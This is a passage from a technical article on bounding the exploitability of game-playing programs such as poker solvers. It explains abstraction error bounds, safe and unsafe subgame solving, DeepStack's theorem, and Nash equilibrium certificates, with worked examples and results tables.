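| Pursuit, 5 moves | About 10,000 | 9.5% | 24.0% |
| Poker, larger version | About 100,000 | 0.9% | 4.0% |
| Goofspiel, 6 cards | About 100,000 | 2.4% | 12.0% |
| Pursuit, 6 moves | About 100,000 | 2.0% | 13.3% |

In all three games, the larger version needed a smaller share of the information sets. If this continued, a very large game might need only a tiny model. CFR+IRA saves memory, but it still goes through the whole tree of the real game in every iteration, which takes too long to be practical for no-limit hold'em.

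The researchers also prove that, with high probability, the strategy approaches an equilibrium of the real game. However, their formula applies only after more than 2ⁿ rounds in a game with n information sets, which is more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ rounds for 10,000 information sets. In the five-move pursuit game, which has about that many information sets, one version of the program reached an exploitability of 0.01 in 38 seconds. As with Cepheus, the useful upper bound came from measuring the finished strategy.

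### A rough estimate for no-limit hold'em

The following estimate uses the competition's version of no-limit hold'em, with stacks of 200 big blinds, and doesn't come from any of these papers. Always folding loses 0.75 big blinds a hand, so a useful bound must be lower than that.

Suppose a model merges two hands, one of which would win an all-in pot that the other would lose. With stacks of 200 big blinds, their payoffs differ by 400 big blinds. If the bound uses the largest payoff error anywhere in the game, it is 2 × 400 = 800 big blinds a hand, which is four times the most a player can lose and more than a thousand times the average loss from always folding.

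Kroer and Sandholm's formula is less pessimistic because it averages payoff errors over the deal. Suppose that merged hands always differ by one percentage point in their chance of winning. In an all-in pot of 400 big blinds, that gap is worth 4 big blinds, so the bound is 8. To bring the bound below 0.75, the gap would have to be less than 0.094 percentage points, so merged hands could differ in outcome in fewer than one deal in a thousand.

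This assumes that the model is perfect in every other way. A total error of 0.001 in the chance probabilities would add 2 × 400 × 0.001 = 0.8 big blinds, more than the 0.75 lost by always folding. Limiting the bet sizes would also add to the bound. If the theorem for ranges applied, and each extra big blind in a bet changed the payoff by at most one big blind, a model would need at least 267 evenly spaced sizes between 0 and 200 to bring that part of the bound below 0.75, while competition models have a handful.

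The true exploitability could be far lower than any of these figures. The formula takes the largest error at every decision, so it allows for players who go all-in with every hand, while sensible players rarely risk a whole stack. In limit hold'em, for example, players can win or lose at most 24 big blinds, so a merge that swaps the largest win for the largest loss gives a bound of 2 × 48 = 96. Hyperborean's 2011 model almost certainly contains such merges, since each of its information sets stands for more than 2,000 real ones on average. Yet the strategy that CFR found in that model was exploitable for 0.104 big blinds, about 900 times less than the bound.

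A tighter bound would have to account for how rarely good strategies build large pots with the hands that the simplified game merges. The exact formula from 2018 does this, but it requires a best response that nobody can compute in no-limit hold'em.

Several recent papers on building simplified models of games compare the models or measure the resulting exploitability, but don't give a numerical bound in advance. *KrwEmd* (2025) uses Fu and colleagues' resolution bound to compare ways of grouping hands, but that bound doesn't limit exploitability. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* plots exploitability against model size in a version of Kuhn poker, which is small enough to measure exploitability directly.

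## What does safe subgame solving guarantee?

No theorem gives a useful bound on the exploitability of a solution to a simplified model of no-limit hold'em, but a program can improve that solution during play. It starts with a blueprint, a strategy for the whole game that it computed in advance. Partway through a hand, it solves the rest of the hand again in more detail. Researchers call this subgame solving, and a method is safe if it can't make the program more exploitable than the blueprint. The blueprint's exploitability is therefore an upper bound on the program's, but nobody knows its value in a game as large as no-limit hold'em.

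### Why a subgame can't be solved alone

A chess program can analyse the current position and ignore positions the game can no longer reach. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses a small game to show why this fails when information is hidden. Someone flips a fair coin, and only player 1 sees the result. She can sell the coin, earning an average of 0.5 points if it landed heads and −0.5 if it landed tails. Or she can let player 2 guess how it landed, losing a point if he is right and winning a point if he is wrong.

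If player 2 guesses heads with probability q, letting him guess earns player 1 an average of 1 − 2q with heads and 2q − 1 with tails. She takes either this or the sale price, whichever is higher.

| Player 2 guesses heads | Player 1's best result with heads | Player 1's best result with tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 (guess) | −0.5 (sell) | 0.25 |
| 25% | 0.5 (either) | −0.5 (either) | 0 |
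| 50% | 0.5 (sell) | 0 (guess) | 0.25 |
| 62.5% | 0.5 (sell) | 0.25 (guess) | 0.375 |
| 75% | 0.5 (sell) | 0.5 (guess) | 0.5 |
| 100% | 0.5 (sell) | 1 (guess) | 0.75 |

Player 1 can average zero by selling every coin, so player 2 has no better strategy than guessing heads a quarter of the time. The value of the game is zero, and the last column is player 2's exploitability.

If player 2 looks only at the guessing game, he has no reason to prefer heads or tails, because a right guess earns him the same either way. But if he guesses each half the time, player 1 can average 0.25 by selling when the coin lands heads and letting him guess when it lands tails. He should guess tails more often only because of the sale prices, even though player 1 can no longer sell by the time he guesses. If the two prices were swapped, he should guess heads three quarters of the time, though the guessing game would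 be the same.

### Unsafe solving and why it often works

The simplest remedy is to assume that both players have followed the blueprint so far and use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each hidden situation. The program then solves the subgame as if those probabilities were correct. Researchers call this unsafe subgame solving.

Brown and Sandholm apply unsafe subgame solving to a deliberately poor blueprint, in which player 1 lets player 2 guess three quarters of the time when the coin is heads and half the time when it is tails. Player 2 guesses heads half the time and tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise forfeits, which gives player 1 a point. Player 2's exploitability is 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the coin is heads with probability 0.75/(0.75 + 0.5) = 60% when player 2 has to guess, so the solver's strategy is always to guess heads. This raises his exploitability to 0.75, because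 player 1 can stop following the blueprint and let him guess only when the coin is tails.

Unsafe subgame solving can fail even with a perfect blueprint. *Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors in which player 2 moves second without seeing player 1's move. If player 1 chooses each move a third of the time, every reply earns player 2 the same amount on average. A solver could therefore return "always rock" as an exact solution of the subgame, and player 1 could then beat it every time by playing paper.

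Player 1 has no moves left in that subgame, so he cannot punish an unbalanced reply there. Ganzfried and Sandholm prove that the danger shrinks when the opponent can punish mistakes inside the subgame. Suppose every strategy that is exploitable for more than ε in the whole game is also exploitable for more than δ within the subgame. Then it follows immediately that solving the subgame to within δ gives a strategy that is exploitable for at most ε in the whole game. Nobody knows how to check this condition in a large poker game, but it may explain why the method often works there. Players still have many decisions to make after the last card, and an opponent can use them to punish someone who bluffs too much.

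Unsafe solving also has practical advantages. The program can group hands more finely than the blueprint did and compare them against the hands the opponent probably holds instead of random ones. It can also use the true size of the pot after an unfamiliar bet, which translation gets wrong. Ganzfried and Sandholm's version played no-limit hold'em better than the blueprint alone against the strongest competition programs of 2013, but this doesn't show that it was less exploitable.

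### Re-solving with a limit for each hand

In *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (2013), Burch, Johanson and Bowling presented the first method for solving subgames separately that had a guarantee for the whole game. They wrote that earlier methods could have unbounded error.

Their method sets a limit on what the opponent can win with each hand she might hold. Let w(I) be the most player 1 could earn from information set I, at the top of the subgame, against player 2's blueprint. Let B(I) be the most she could earn there against his new strategy. Re-solving requires

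B(I) ≤ w(I) for every I

The new strategy is safe because player 1's best response to it can't earn more than her best response to the old one. Player 2 hasn't changed anything outside the subgame, so player 1's options there are worth the same as before. Within the subgame, none of player 1's hands is worth more than before.

To find such a strategy, the program solves a slightly altered game, called a gadget game. At the start, player 1 sees her hand and chooses between taking w(I) and entering the subgame. She can always get w(I) by taking it, and player 2 can prevent her from getting more by playing his blueprint. An optimal strategy for player 2 must do as well, which is possible only if she can't get more than w(I) by entering the subgame with any hand.

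In practice, the limits are approximate and the solver stops early. Moravčík and colleagues extended the theorem to cover both errors. If the limits are wrong by a total of ε₁ and the solution of the gadget game is exploitable for ε₂ within that game, then

new exploitability ≤ old exploitability + ε₁ + ε₂

In the coin game, player 1 earns 0 with heads and 0.5 with tails if she lets the blueprint guess, so these are the limits. If player 2 never forfeits, the limits allow any q from 50% to 75%, with an exploitability between 0.25 and 0.5. The limits also allow the blueprint itself, so re-solving may leave player 2 forfeiting a quarter of the time. Brown and Sandholm explain that re-solving was originally meant to save memory, not to improve a strategy. A program could discard its strategy for a subgame, keep only the limits, and reconstruct an equally good strategy when needed.

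### Pushing below the limits

In 2016, Matej Moravčík, Martin Schmid and others published max-margin solving, a method designed to improve on the blueprint strategy. Schmid's *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes using it to refine a program's play near the end of the game, once the rest is small enough to solve. The method looks for the strategy that maximises the smallest margin w(I) − B(I) over all of player 1's information sets at the top of the subgame. No margin can be negative, because the blueprint has margins of zero. If every best response by player 1 enters the subgame with a hand that has a positive margin, exploitability falls.

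In the coin game, the margin is 2q − 1 with heads and 1.5 − 2q with tails. The smaller of the two is largest at q = 62.5%, where both are 0.25, and exploitability falls from 0.5 to 0.375. That exploitability is worse than from guessing evenly, which re-solving could have found by luck. Max-margin gives equal priority to protecting against heads and against tails, although player 1 would rather sell a coin that landed heads.

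Brown and Sandholm's reach subgame solving takes that into account. With heads, player 1 can sell the coin for 0.5 but earns 0 if she lets the blueprint guess. Letting it guess is therefore a mistake that loses her 0.5, which Brown and Sandholm call a gift. Player 2 can let heads be worth up to 0.5 more in the guessing game without giving her a reason to enter it. Raising the limit for heads to 0.5 changes its margin to 2q − 0.5. The two margins are now equal at q = 50%, and exploitability falls to 0.25.

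By their theorem, if player 1's best response to the new strategy enters the subgame with information set I, exploitability falls by at least the margin at I times the probability of reaching I when player 1 tries to get there. Here player 1 enters with tails, which comes up half the time and has a margin of 0.5. The guaranteed improvement is therefore 0.25, which is exactly what player 2 gains. The optimal 25% also satisfies the raised limits, but max-margin doesn't choose it because its margin with heads is zero.

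A program that solves whichever subgame it reaches has in effect solved all of them, so it must not use the same gift in full in each one. Suppose letting player 2 guess leads to one of two identical guessing games, each half the time. If he re-solved only one, he could let heads be worth 1 more to player 1 there, which adds 0.5 on average. But he would do the same in the other, and together they would add 1, making it profitable for player 1 to let him guess. Brown and Sandholm's safe version therefore lets the value rise by at most 0.5 in each game.

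### How much exploitability falls

Brown and Sandholm measured these methods in shortened versions of no-limit hold'em with only a few bet sizes, where a computer can find an exact best response. Flop hold'em ends after the second betting round and turn hold'em after the third. The blueprints treated every hand separately until the last round, where hands were merged into groups and subgame solving began. The table gives exploitability in mbb/h for some of their settings.

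| Method | Large flop game, 200 groups | Large flop game, 30,000 groups | Turn game, 20,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 283.7 | 41.4 | 345.5 |
| Unsafe | 65.6 | 396.8 | 79.3 |
| Re-solving | 179.6 | 23.1 | 251.8 |
| Max-margin | 134.7 | 19.5 | 234.4 |
| Reach max-margin | 134.0 | 18.8 | 233.5 |
| Re-solving with estimated values | 52.6 | 30.1 | 76.4 |
| Reach, with estimates treated as uncertain | 49.3 | 9.8 | 72.6 |

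All the safe methods reduced exploitability, but unsafe solving usually reduced it much more. It did better than re-solving and both versions of max-margin in eight of the nine settings tested. In the ninth, it made a good blueprint almost ten times as exploitable. A developer who tested only the other eight settings would not have seen this failure, and in no-limit hold'em nobody can measure exploitability to check for it.

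The safe methods avoid that risk, but if the blueprint is very exploitable, the resulting strategy can be too. If a developer used the 2016 version of Slumbot as a blueprint, for example, safety would guarantee only that exploitability doesn't rise above Slumbot's own, which is unknown but at least the 4,020 mbb/h that local best response won against it. Subgame solving also can't correct the blueprint's mistakes from before the subgame begins.

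### Aiming for the right values

The limits in re-solving come from a flawed blueprint, so meeting them doesn't require good play. A program could instead set the limits by estimating what each hand would be worth if player 2 had the best possible strategy in every subgame. In the coin game, the correct values are 0.5 with heads and −0.5 with tails. With these values as limits, q must be exactly 25%, which is the optimal strategy.

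A program has to estimate these values, and here it gives up the guarantee against doing worse than the blueprint. Brown and Sandholm prove a different bound for max-margin in games where both players see every action. If no estimate is wrong by more than Δ, then

exploitability ≤ lowest exploitability achievable by changing only the subgames + 2Δ

For example, suppose player 2 estimates −0.3 for tails instead of −0.5. Max-margin then chooses q = 30%, which has an exploitability of 0.05, while the theorem's bound is 0.4. In a large game, neither term on the right-hand side of the bound is known. The first depends on the blueprint's play outside the subgames, and computing Δ requires the values that the program is estimating.

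Some evidence suggests that a poor strategy can still provide good estimates. Brown and Sandholm solved a model 0.02% the size of flop hold'em. One player's strategy from this model lost 112 mbb/h to a best response, while perfect play would have lost about 37. But the loss estimated from the model for that player was 35, close to the loss under perfect play. Re-solving with estimated values gave lower exploitability than the safe methods in eight of the nine settings. The exception was again the large flop game with 30,000 groups.

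A solver can also follow its estimates too closely. Suppose the estimates are 1 for one hand and 10 for another, and player 2 can choose between two strategies. The first limits the hands to 0.99 and 9.99, and the second limits them to 1.01 and 0. Re-solving picks the first strategy because the second exceeds the estimate for the first hand by 0.01. But if the estimates could be off by a point, the second strategy is much safer. The method in the last row of the table accounts for such errors by treating each estimate as a range of possible values.

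### Answering a bet that the model lacks

Subgame solving is also an alternative to translation. When an opponent makes a bet that the blueprint doesn't contain, the program can add the bet and solve the subgame that follows, then do the same for the next unfamiliar bet. Brown and Sandholm call this nested subgame solving.

"Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games" reports a test in flop hold'em where one player could bet half the pot or the whole pot, while the opponent could also bet three quarters of the pot. When the first player used Ganzfried and Sandholm's translation rule to respond to the extra bet size, its exploitability was 1,465 mbb/h, almost twice that of always folding. Solving the subgame instead cut this by about 90%, to 150 mbb/h with nested re-solving, 122 with max-margin and 119 with reach max-margin.

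To set limits after an unfamiliar bet, a program needs an estimate of what the bet is worth to the opponent with each hand. A strictly safe version would define the blueprint's reply by translation and compute a best response to it, but translation is so exploitable that these limits would permit very bad play. Brown and Sandholm instead use what the opponent could earn from the bets in the model, assuming that the unfamiliar bet is worth about as much as the best of those. They observed, but did not prove, that a few good bet sizes usually make the estimate accurate enough.

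Libratus, a no-limit hold'em program, played from a blueprint in the first two betting rounds. It solved a subgame on reaching the third round and again after every opponent bet from then on. In January 2017 it beat four leading professionals by 147 mbb/h over 120,000 hands. Nobody has an upper bound on its exploitability, because the exact measurements come from much smaller games.

### What DeepStack's theorem requires

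DeepStack has no blueprint for the whole game. It re-solves at every decision, using only its own range and a limit for each hand the opponent might hold, both carried over from the previous decision.

After solving a subgame and choosing an action, DeepStack updates its range by Bayes' rule and replaces the limits with the opponent's values after that action. When a new public card appears, it replaces the limits with the values for that card from its last solution. When the opponent acts, it changes neither the range nor the limits. The old limits remain valid because they cover the opponent's best action, and no other action can be worth more to her. DeepStack can therefore start from the real pot after any bet, without translating the bet to another size. *Student of Games* (2021) uses the same procedure in an algorithm for games with and without hidden information.

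Solving to the end of the game at every decision would take too long, so in the first two betting rounds DeepStack looks ahead only to the end of the round. A neural network then estimates what each hand is worth. The value of a poker hand depends on what else both players might hold, so the network takes both ranges as input and returns a value for every hand, whereas a chess evaluation is one number for one position. The solver, CFR, changes the ranges on every iteration, so it has to query the network again each time.

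Moravčík and colleagues prove that after d re-solving steps, exploitability is at most

(d + 1) × k / √T + (2d + 1) × j × ε

where T is the number of CFR rounds and ε limits the network's error, added up over the opponent's possible hands. The constants k and j depend on the game and on where the lookahead stops.

This is an absolute bound, unlike the guarantees relative to a blueprint, but the numbers make it useless for certification. The proof sets k to the range of possible payoffs times the number of information sets in the lookahead times the square root of the number of actions. DeepStack's first decision alone has 169 strategically different starting hands and five actions. With a payoff range of 400 big blinds and 1,000 rounds of CFR, the first term is at least

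400 × 169 × √5 / √1,000 ≈ 4,800 big blinds per hand

even if the network is perfect. The most a player can lose is 200.

The theorem is also difficult to use because it requires knowing the network's worst error over every pair of ranges that CFR might produce. Moravčík and colleagues measured its average error on random situations left out of training. The average Huber loss, a standard measure of error, was 0.026 of the pot for the network used after the fourth public card and 0.034 for the one used after the third. Some of this error may be harmless, because a situation can have several equilibria with different values. But a low average doesn't rule out a large error in a rare situation, and an opponent who knew about such an error could try to steer play towards it. The training examples also came from solved games with only pot-sized and all-in bets, so even a network that matched them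 perfectly wouldn't give the correct values for the full game.

The theorem also does not cover DeepStack as it actually played, although local best response failed to beat it. To act within seconds, DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes in its lookahead, which Moravčík and colleagues say "voids the soundness property". If an omitted bet would be worth more to the opponent than all the others, the limits DeepStack carries forward are too low, and it may be impossible to meet them. It also takes the limits from its own self-play instead of from a best response, because this generally produced less exploitable strategies in preliminary tests on smaller games. When it acts first in a round, it relies heavily on a guess about the opponent's range and loses the guarantee if the guess is wrong. These choices may all still improve its play.

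### What is the strategy of a program that searches?

Exploitability is defined for a fixed strategy, but a program that searches during play produces its strategy one decision at a time. Researchers often tested such programs by tabulating what they would do in every situation and calculating the table's exploitability. *Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games* (Šustr, Schmid and colleagues, 2020) shows that this can give the wrong answer.

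In their example, player 1 secretly chooses heads or tails. Chance then publicly selects situation A or B, and player 2 chooses heads or tails. Player 1 wins a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ. Player 2 is safe if his chances of playing heads in A and in B average one half, so playing heads in A and tails in B is optimal.

A program called PlayCache plays heads in whichever of two situations, A and B, it meets first and tails in the other, and it remembers these answers. If a tester asks about A and then B, she records heads in A and tails in B, a strategy with an exploitability of zero. If she asks in the opposite order, she records the reverse, which is also optimal. But PlayCache always plays heads in its first match, so an opponent who knows this wins a point. After that, its strategy is fixed and optimal, so its average loss over n matches is 1/n. If someone restarted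 the program before every match, it would lose a point every time. To detect this, the tester would also have to restart it between questions.

Šustr and colleagues propose a definition that covers such programs. A program is ε-sound if, over any number of matches and against any opponent, its average result is at least as good as that of some fixed strategy with an exploitability of at most ε. PlayCache is only 1-sound because of its first match. If a program's answers don't depend on earlier matches, ε is the exploitability of the table. Otherwise, the tester must find a best response to the whole series of matches, and that calculation grows exponentially with the number of matches.

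Online Outcome Sampling is a search method whose developers had claimed that it approaches an equilibrium as search time increases. Šustr and colleagues found that it has only a weaker property, which they call local consistency. In each situation it plays as some equilibrium would, but not necessarily the same equilibrium in different situations. For example, one optimal strategy plays heads in A and another plays heads in B, but a program that plays heads in both always loses to an opponent who plays heads. Such a mismatch is harmless in games without hidden information, but their experiments confirmed that an opponent could exploit the method in two small games with hidden information.

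DeepStack avoids part of this problem. Moravčík and colleagues point out that it calculates its probabilities deterministically, so it would produce the same probabilities each time it faced the same situation. It therefore has a fixed strategy, although nobody could write it all down.

### When there is too much to keep in view

All the safe methods so far need a list of every situation that the players' common knowledge doesn't rule out. Player 1 starts with the situations that fit what she has seen. Player 2 may not know what she has seen, so she also has to consider the situations he might think are possible, then those he might think she thinks are possible, and so on. The resulting set is called the common-knowledge closure. In Texas hold'em it contains at most about 1.6 million pairs of hands, because both players see the bets and public cards.

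In Fog of War chess, a single information set can contain 10 million positions. Including the positions that the opponent might think are possible can bring the number to 10¹⁴. Zhang and Sandholm (2021) therefore proposed knowledge-limited subgame solving in *Subgame solving without common knowledge*. In the simplest form of this method, the program keeps only positions consistent with what it has seen, and assumes that it would follow the blueprint everywhere else.

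This assumption can make the method unsafe. Suppose chance picks a number from 1 to 100 and shows it only to player 1. Both players then choose heads or tails, and player 2 wins a point if they match and loses one if they don't. Player 1's blueprint plays heads 52% of the time whatever the number is, so its exploitability is 0.04. When she sees the number 37, she assumes that she would still play heads 52% of the time with the other 99 numbers. Always playing tails with 37 lowers her overall rate of heads to 51.5%, which is closer to an even split. But she would reason the same way with every other number, so she always plays tails, and player 2 can win a point every time by playing tails too. With N numbers instead of 100, exploitability can grow by a factor proportional to N.

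Zhang and Sandholm give two ways to restore safety. The program can add each new solution to its blueprint permanently, but use it only in later games. Each later solution takes the earlier ones into account, so exploitability never rises. But the program has to store every solution, and it can't benefit from a search during the game in which it runs that search. Alternatively, it can limit how often it departs from the blueprint. In the example, player 2 can't distinguish any of the 100 numbers, so player 1 can safely use the new solution only 1% of the time with each. This lowers her overall rate of heads from 52% to 51.5%, the same reduction that a single change produced before.

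If the program uses the method everywhere without these precautions, it still has the weaker guarantee that no optimal strategy can exploit the result, so an opponent who wants to exploit it has to become exploitable herself. This limits what a cautious opponent can win, but it isn't an upper bound on exploitability, because exploitability also covers opponents who don't care about their own weaknesses. In experiments on practical games of medium size, the method always reduced exploitability. Those results suggest that the 100-number game is unusual, but nobody can check whether the method also reduces exploitability in the large games where programs need it.

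Recent programs have continued to use smaller subgames. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) uses a version in which both players can change their strategies throughout the reduced subgame, whereas the original method keeps some strategies fixed at the blueprint's probabilities. Obscuro, Zhang and Sandholm's 2025 program for Fog of War chess, combines re-solving with max-margin. Its blueprint on each move is the strategy saved from its search on the previous move, so it has no blueprint on the first move. Even if every later search were safe, the guarantee would only be relative to the strategy from that first search, whose exploitability nobody has measured.

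## Can an upper bound be proved from part of the game?

Safe subgame solving limits a program's exploitability to roughly that of its blueprint or first search, but the exploitability of that starting strategy still has to be measured. Computing an exact best response would measure it, but requires visiting every state. Zhang and Sandholm (2020) showed in *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games* that searching part of the tree can be enough to prove a bound. In their experiments, they proved strategies optimal without expanding more than 30% of any game.

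### Best and worst cases for the missing branches

Their method uses a pseudogame, a game tree with some branches closed. It replaces the contents of each closed branch with a lower and an upper bound on what player 1 could receive there. These bounds have to be correct, but they can be loose.

The next step is to solve the pseudogame twice. The first time, every closed branch gives player 1 the worst result possible in that branch. Her optimal strategy then guarantees her some amount α*. The real endings are at least as good for her, so this strategy also guarantees α* in the full game, however she plays inside the closed branches. The second time, every closed branch gives her the best result possible in that branch. Player 2's optimal strategy then holds her to at most some amount β*, and it does the same in the full game.

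The unknown value of the game, v₁, lies between these numbers. Player 1's strategy is exploitable for at most v₁ − α*, and player 2's for at most β* − v₁. When they are added, v₁ cancels:

(v₁ − α*) + (β* − v₁) = β* − α*

Exploitability averaged over the two seats is therefore at most (β* − α*)/2. The certificate consists of the partial tree and the two strategies.

### A branch that nobody has to open

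Suppose player 1 chooses A, B or C. Player 2 can see whether she chose C, but he can't tell A from B. After A or B he chooses a or b, and the game ends with one of these payoffs to player 1:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 3 |

After C, he chooses c or d. If he chooses d, the game ends and player 1 receives 1. If he chooses c, play enters a huge branch in which she could receive anything from −10 to 2.5.

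At first, everything after C is closed, so C has limits of −10 and 2.5. In the worst case C is worth −10 to player 1, so she avoids it. If she plays A with probability p and B otherwise, she averages 1 + 3p against a and 3 − 3p against b. These are equal at p = 1/3, which guarantees her 2. In the best case C is worth 2.5 to her. Player 2 can hold A and B to 2 by choosing a and b equally often, but he can't lower the value of C. So α* = 2 and β* = 2.5, and the average exploitability of the two strategies is at most 0.25.

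If we now open C but leave the branch behind c closed, we see that player 2 can answer C with d, which gives player 1 only 1. Even in the best case she no longer gains by choosing C, so β* falls to 2. The gap is now zero, so both strategies are optimal. We don't need to search the branch behind c, however large it is, because play reaches it only if both players depart from their strategies.

Zhang and Sandholm's algorithm decides what to open in the same way. It starts with the whole game closed and solves the pseudogame twice. It then opens every closed branch that the players would reach if each were optimistic about the closed branches. In the example, an optimistic player 1 tries C in the first round but not in the second. When no such branch is left, the algorithm stops with an exact solution. A developer who accepts a small exploitability can stop it earlier.

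Checking a certificate is much easier than finding one. The checker computes a best response for each player in the partial tree, using the payoff limits that favour that player, which takes time proportional to the tree's size. The check is valid even if the solver is faulty, as long as the payoff limits are correct.

### When is a small certificate possible?

In a game without hidden information or chance, where players alternate turns and always have the same number of moves to choose from, a proof tree is a certificate. If the game has N endings, the tree contains about √N of them.

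Small certificates also exist for games in which each player makes a single choice without seeing the other's. Suppose payoffs run from 0 to 1 and each player has a million options, so the full table has 10¹² entries. By an earlier theorem, there is a pair of strategies, each using only about log(1,000,000)/ε² options, from which neither player can gain more than ε by switching. For ε = 0.1, that is about 1,400 options per player, ignoring constant factors. The certificate must include the entries for each of those options against every option the other player has, which is about 2.8 billion entries, or 0.3% of the table. An exact certificate can still need the whole table, because in some games every equilibrium uses every option.

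Zhang and Sandholm extended this result to longer games in which the players learn little as they play. They also found a game with no small certificate. Two players play T rounds of matching pennies, each worth 1/T of a point. After each round, player 2 learns what player 1 chose, but player 1 never learns what player 2 chose. The tree has N = 4ᵀ endings, and any certificate that limits how much each player can gain to ε needs about N^(1 − O(ε)) nodes, which grows almost in proportion to N when ε is small.

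Player 1 has to stay unpredictable in every round, because player 2 sees her earlier choices and could exploit a pattern. She must therefore be ready to play almost any of the 2ᵀ possible sequences, and the certificate has to combine each of those with the 2ᵀ sequences player 2 might choose. Leaving out the last rounds helps only a little. With 20 rounds, leaving out the last two reduces the tree from 1.1 trillion endings to 69 billion, but leaves a tenth of a point undecided.

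Yet this game is easy to solve. If player 1 tosses a fair coin in every round, player 2 cannot change player 1's average result. This one-sentence argument covers the whole tree, as the symmetry argument did for the game with coins on a table. The theorem rules out only small certificates of one kind, so a short proof of another kind may still exist.

Even when a small certificate exists, it can be hard to find. Zhang and Sandholm proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a certificate whose size is within a factor proportional to log N of the smallest. That result assumes the algorithm has the whole tree. An algorithm that has to discover the tree as it goes can need time exponential in the size of the smallest certificate. For example, a lock might have 40 switches, where one setting gives a reward of 1 and all others give 0. The winning sequence is a tiny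 certificate, since nobody can receive more than 1, but finding it could take 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, attempts.

One reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, objected that the algorithm has no guaranteed limit on its running time. In an infinite game, it may run forever even if a finite certificate exists. The paper suggests preventing this by also opening the shallowest closed branch in every round.

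### How much of each game did the algorithm open?

Zhang and Sandholm tested the algorithm on a pursuit game, Leduc hold'em and Goofspiel. In Goofspiel, players bid for prizes worth 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each player has one bidding card of each value and can use each card only once. The players learn who won each prize but not what the other player bid. In one variant, player 2 sees player 1's bid before bidding, and nothing stays hidden. In another, the prizes come in random order. The last column shows how much of the game was left after the researchers removed every node the proof didn't need.

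| Game | Nodes | Share opened | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit game | 234,705 | 5.8% | 2.4% |
| Goofspiel without hidden bids, 6 prizes | 2,006,323 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Goofspiel, 4 prizes | 2,229 | 27.5% | 13.2% |
| Goofspiel, 5 prizes | 55,731 | 20.5% | 15.3% |
| Goofspiel, 6 prizes | 2,006,323 | 13.3% | 8.5% |
| Goofspiel in random order, 5 prizes | 8,530,656 | 21.7% | 16.3% |
| Leduc hold'em, 5 ranks | 197,736 | 13.3% | 6.5% |
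| Leduc hold'em, 13 ranks | 3,578,472 | 9.4% | 3.0% |

All of these certificates are exact, apart from the solver's rounding. The Leduc result is the most striking because this version allows unlimited raises, which makes the game infinite. The algorithm never opened a branch with more than 12 raises in a row, so the table compares its certificates with a version of the game limited to 12.

Hidden information makes certificates larger. The two six-prize games without random order have equally large trees, but the one with hidden bids needed a certificate almost 40 times larger. Chance also increases the size, since the certificate has to cover every order in which the prizes might appear.

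As the games grew, the algorithm opened a smaller share of the tree, but the certificates still grew quickly. When the number of prizes in ordinary Goofspiel increased from four to six, the game became 900 times larger and the part the algorithm opened became about 430 times larger.

### Bounds from playing the game

The first algorithm could jump to any point in the tree, and in the experiments it had access to the exact probability of every chance event. Many simulators only let a user play from the beginning and watch what happens. In *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2020) adapted the method to such simulators. The resulting bounds hold with high probability rather than with certainty.

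The algorithm adds the positions from each game it plays to a growing pseudogame, and it estimates the probabilities of chance events from how often each outcome has come up. To allow for bad luck in the sample, it widens the payoff limits at each chance event by ρ times the range of payoffs that could still follow, where

ρ = √[(k × ln 2 + ln(t² × C × n)) / (2m)]

Here k is the number of possible outcomes, m is the number of times the algorithm has seen this event, t is the number of games it has played, C is the number of chance events in the pseudogame, and n is the number of players. The probability that all the limits are correct at once is at least 1 − 2/t².

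In a two-player game with a single coin toss and payoffs that range over 20 points, ρ is about 0.089 after 1,000 games, so the algorithm widens the limits by 1.8 points in each direction. After 100,000 games, it widens them by 0.22 points. Zhang and Sandholm proved that the gap between the limits shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log t / t), and that no algorithm with the same kind of guarantee can improve on that rate.

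The method doesn't need to know the odds in advance, but it needs a list of the legal moves and correct payoff limits at every position it visits. Without the limits, a branch too rare to have appeared in any sample could contain a payoff large enough to overturn the result. If the odds are known, as they are for a shuffled deck, the algorithm can use them instead of sampling.

The researchers tested the method on Goofspiel with four prizes in random order, which has 54,421 nodes, and on a version of Leduc hold'em with 166,366 nodes. In both, it found what they call nontrivial certificates after fewer plays than the game tree has nodes. This is a low standard, since any bound smaller than the whole payoff range counts as nontrivial. That range is 20 points in Goofspiel and 26 in Leduc hold'em.

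### Bounds against a list of opponents

Some simulators are too complicated to explore as a tree. Researchers then often estimate the result of every pairing of programs and solve the resulting table as a game in which each program is a single move, as AlphaStar's developers did to compare leagues. This approach is called empirical game-theoretic analysis.

If every estimate in the table is within τ of the true value, a player who deviates from an equilibrium of the estimated table to another strategy in the table can gain at most 2τ in the true one. The reasoning is the same as for the 2δ bound on a model with payoff errors of at most δ. The survey *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) calls a table whose estimates are all within τ a uniform approximation. The standard way to get one is to compute a confidence interval for each entry, with the intervals wide enough that they probably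 all contain the true values.

For K entries with results between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of games needed per pairing as

m = ln(2K / δ) / (2τ²)

where δ is the accepted chance of any error. With 100 programs on each side, K is 10,000 in a zero-sum game. Estimating every entry to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 2,580 games per pairing, or 26 million in total, and the resulting bound is 0.1. Halving the bound would take four times as many games. Adding programs hardly changes the number of games per pairing, but it increases the number of pairings.

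Sampling in rounds can reduce the number of samples needed, because a tester can drop a pairing once it clearly can't affect the answer. *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (2022) develops such an algorithm. An earlier paper, *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019), presents one algorithm that uses many samples and always gives a guarantee, and another that uses fewer but can run out of samples and fail.

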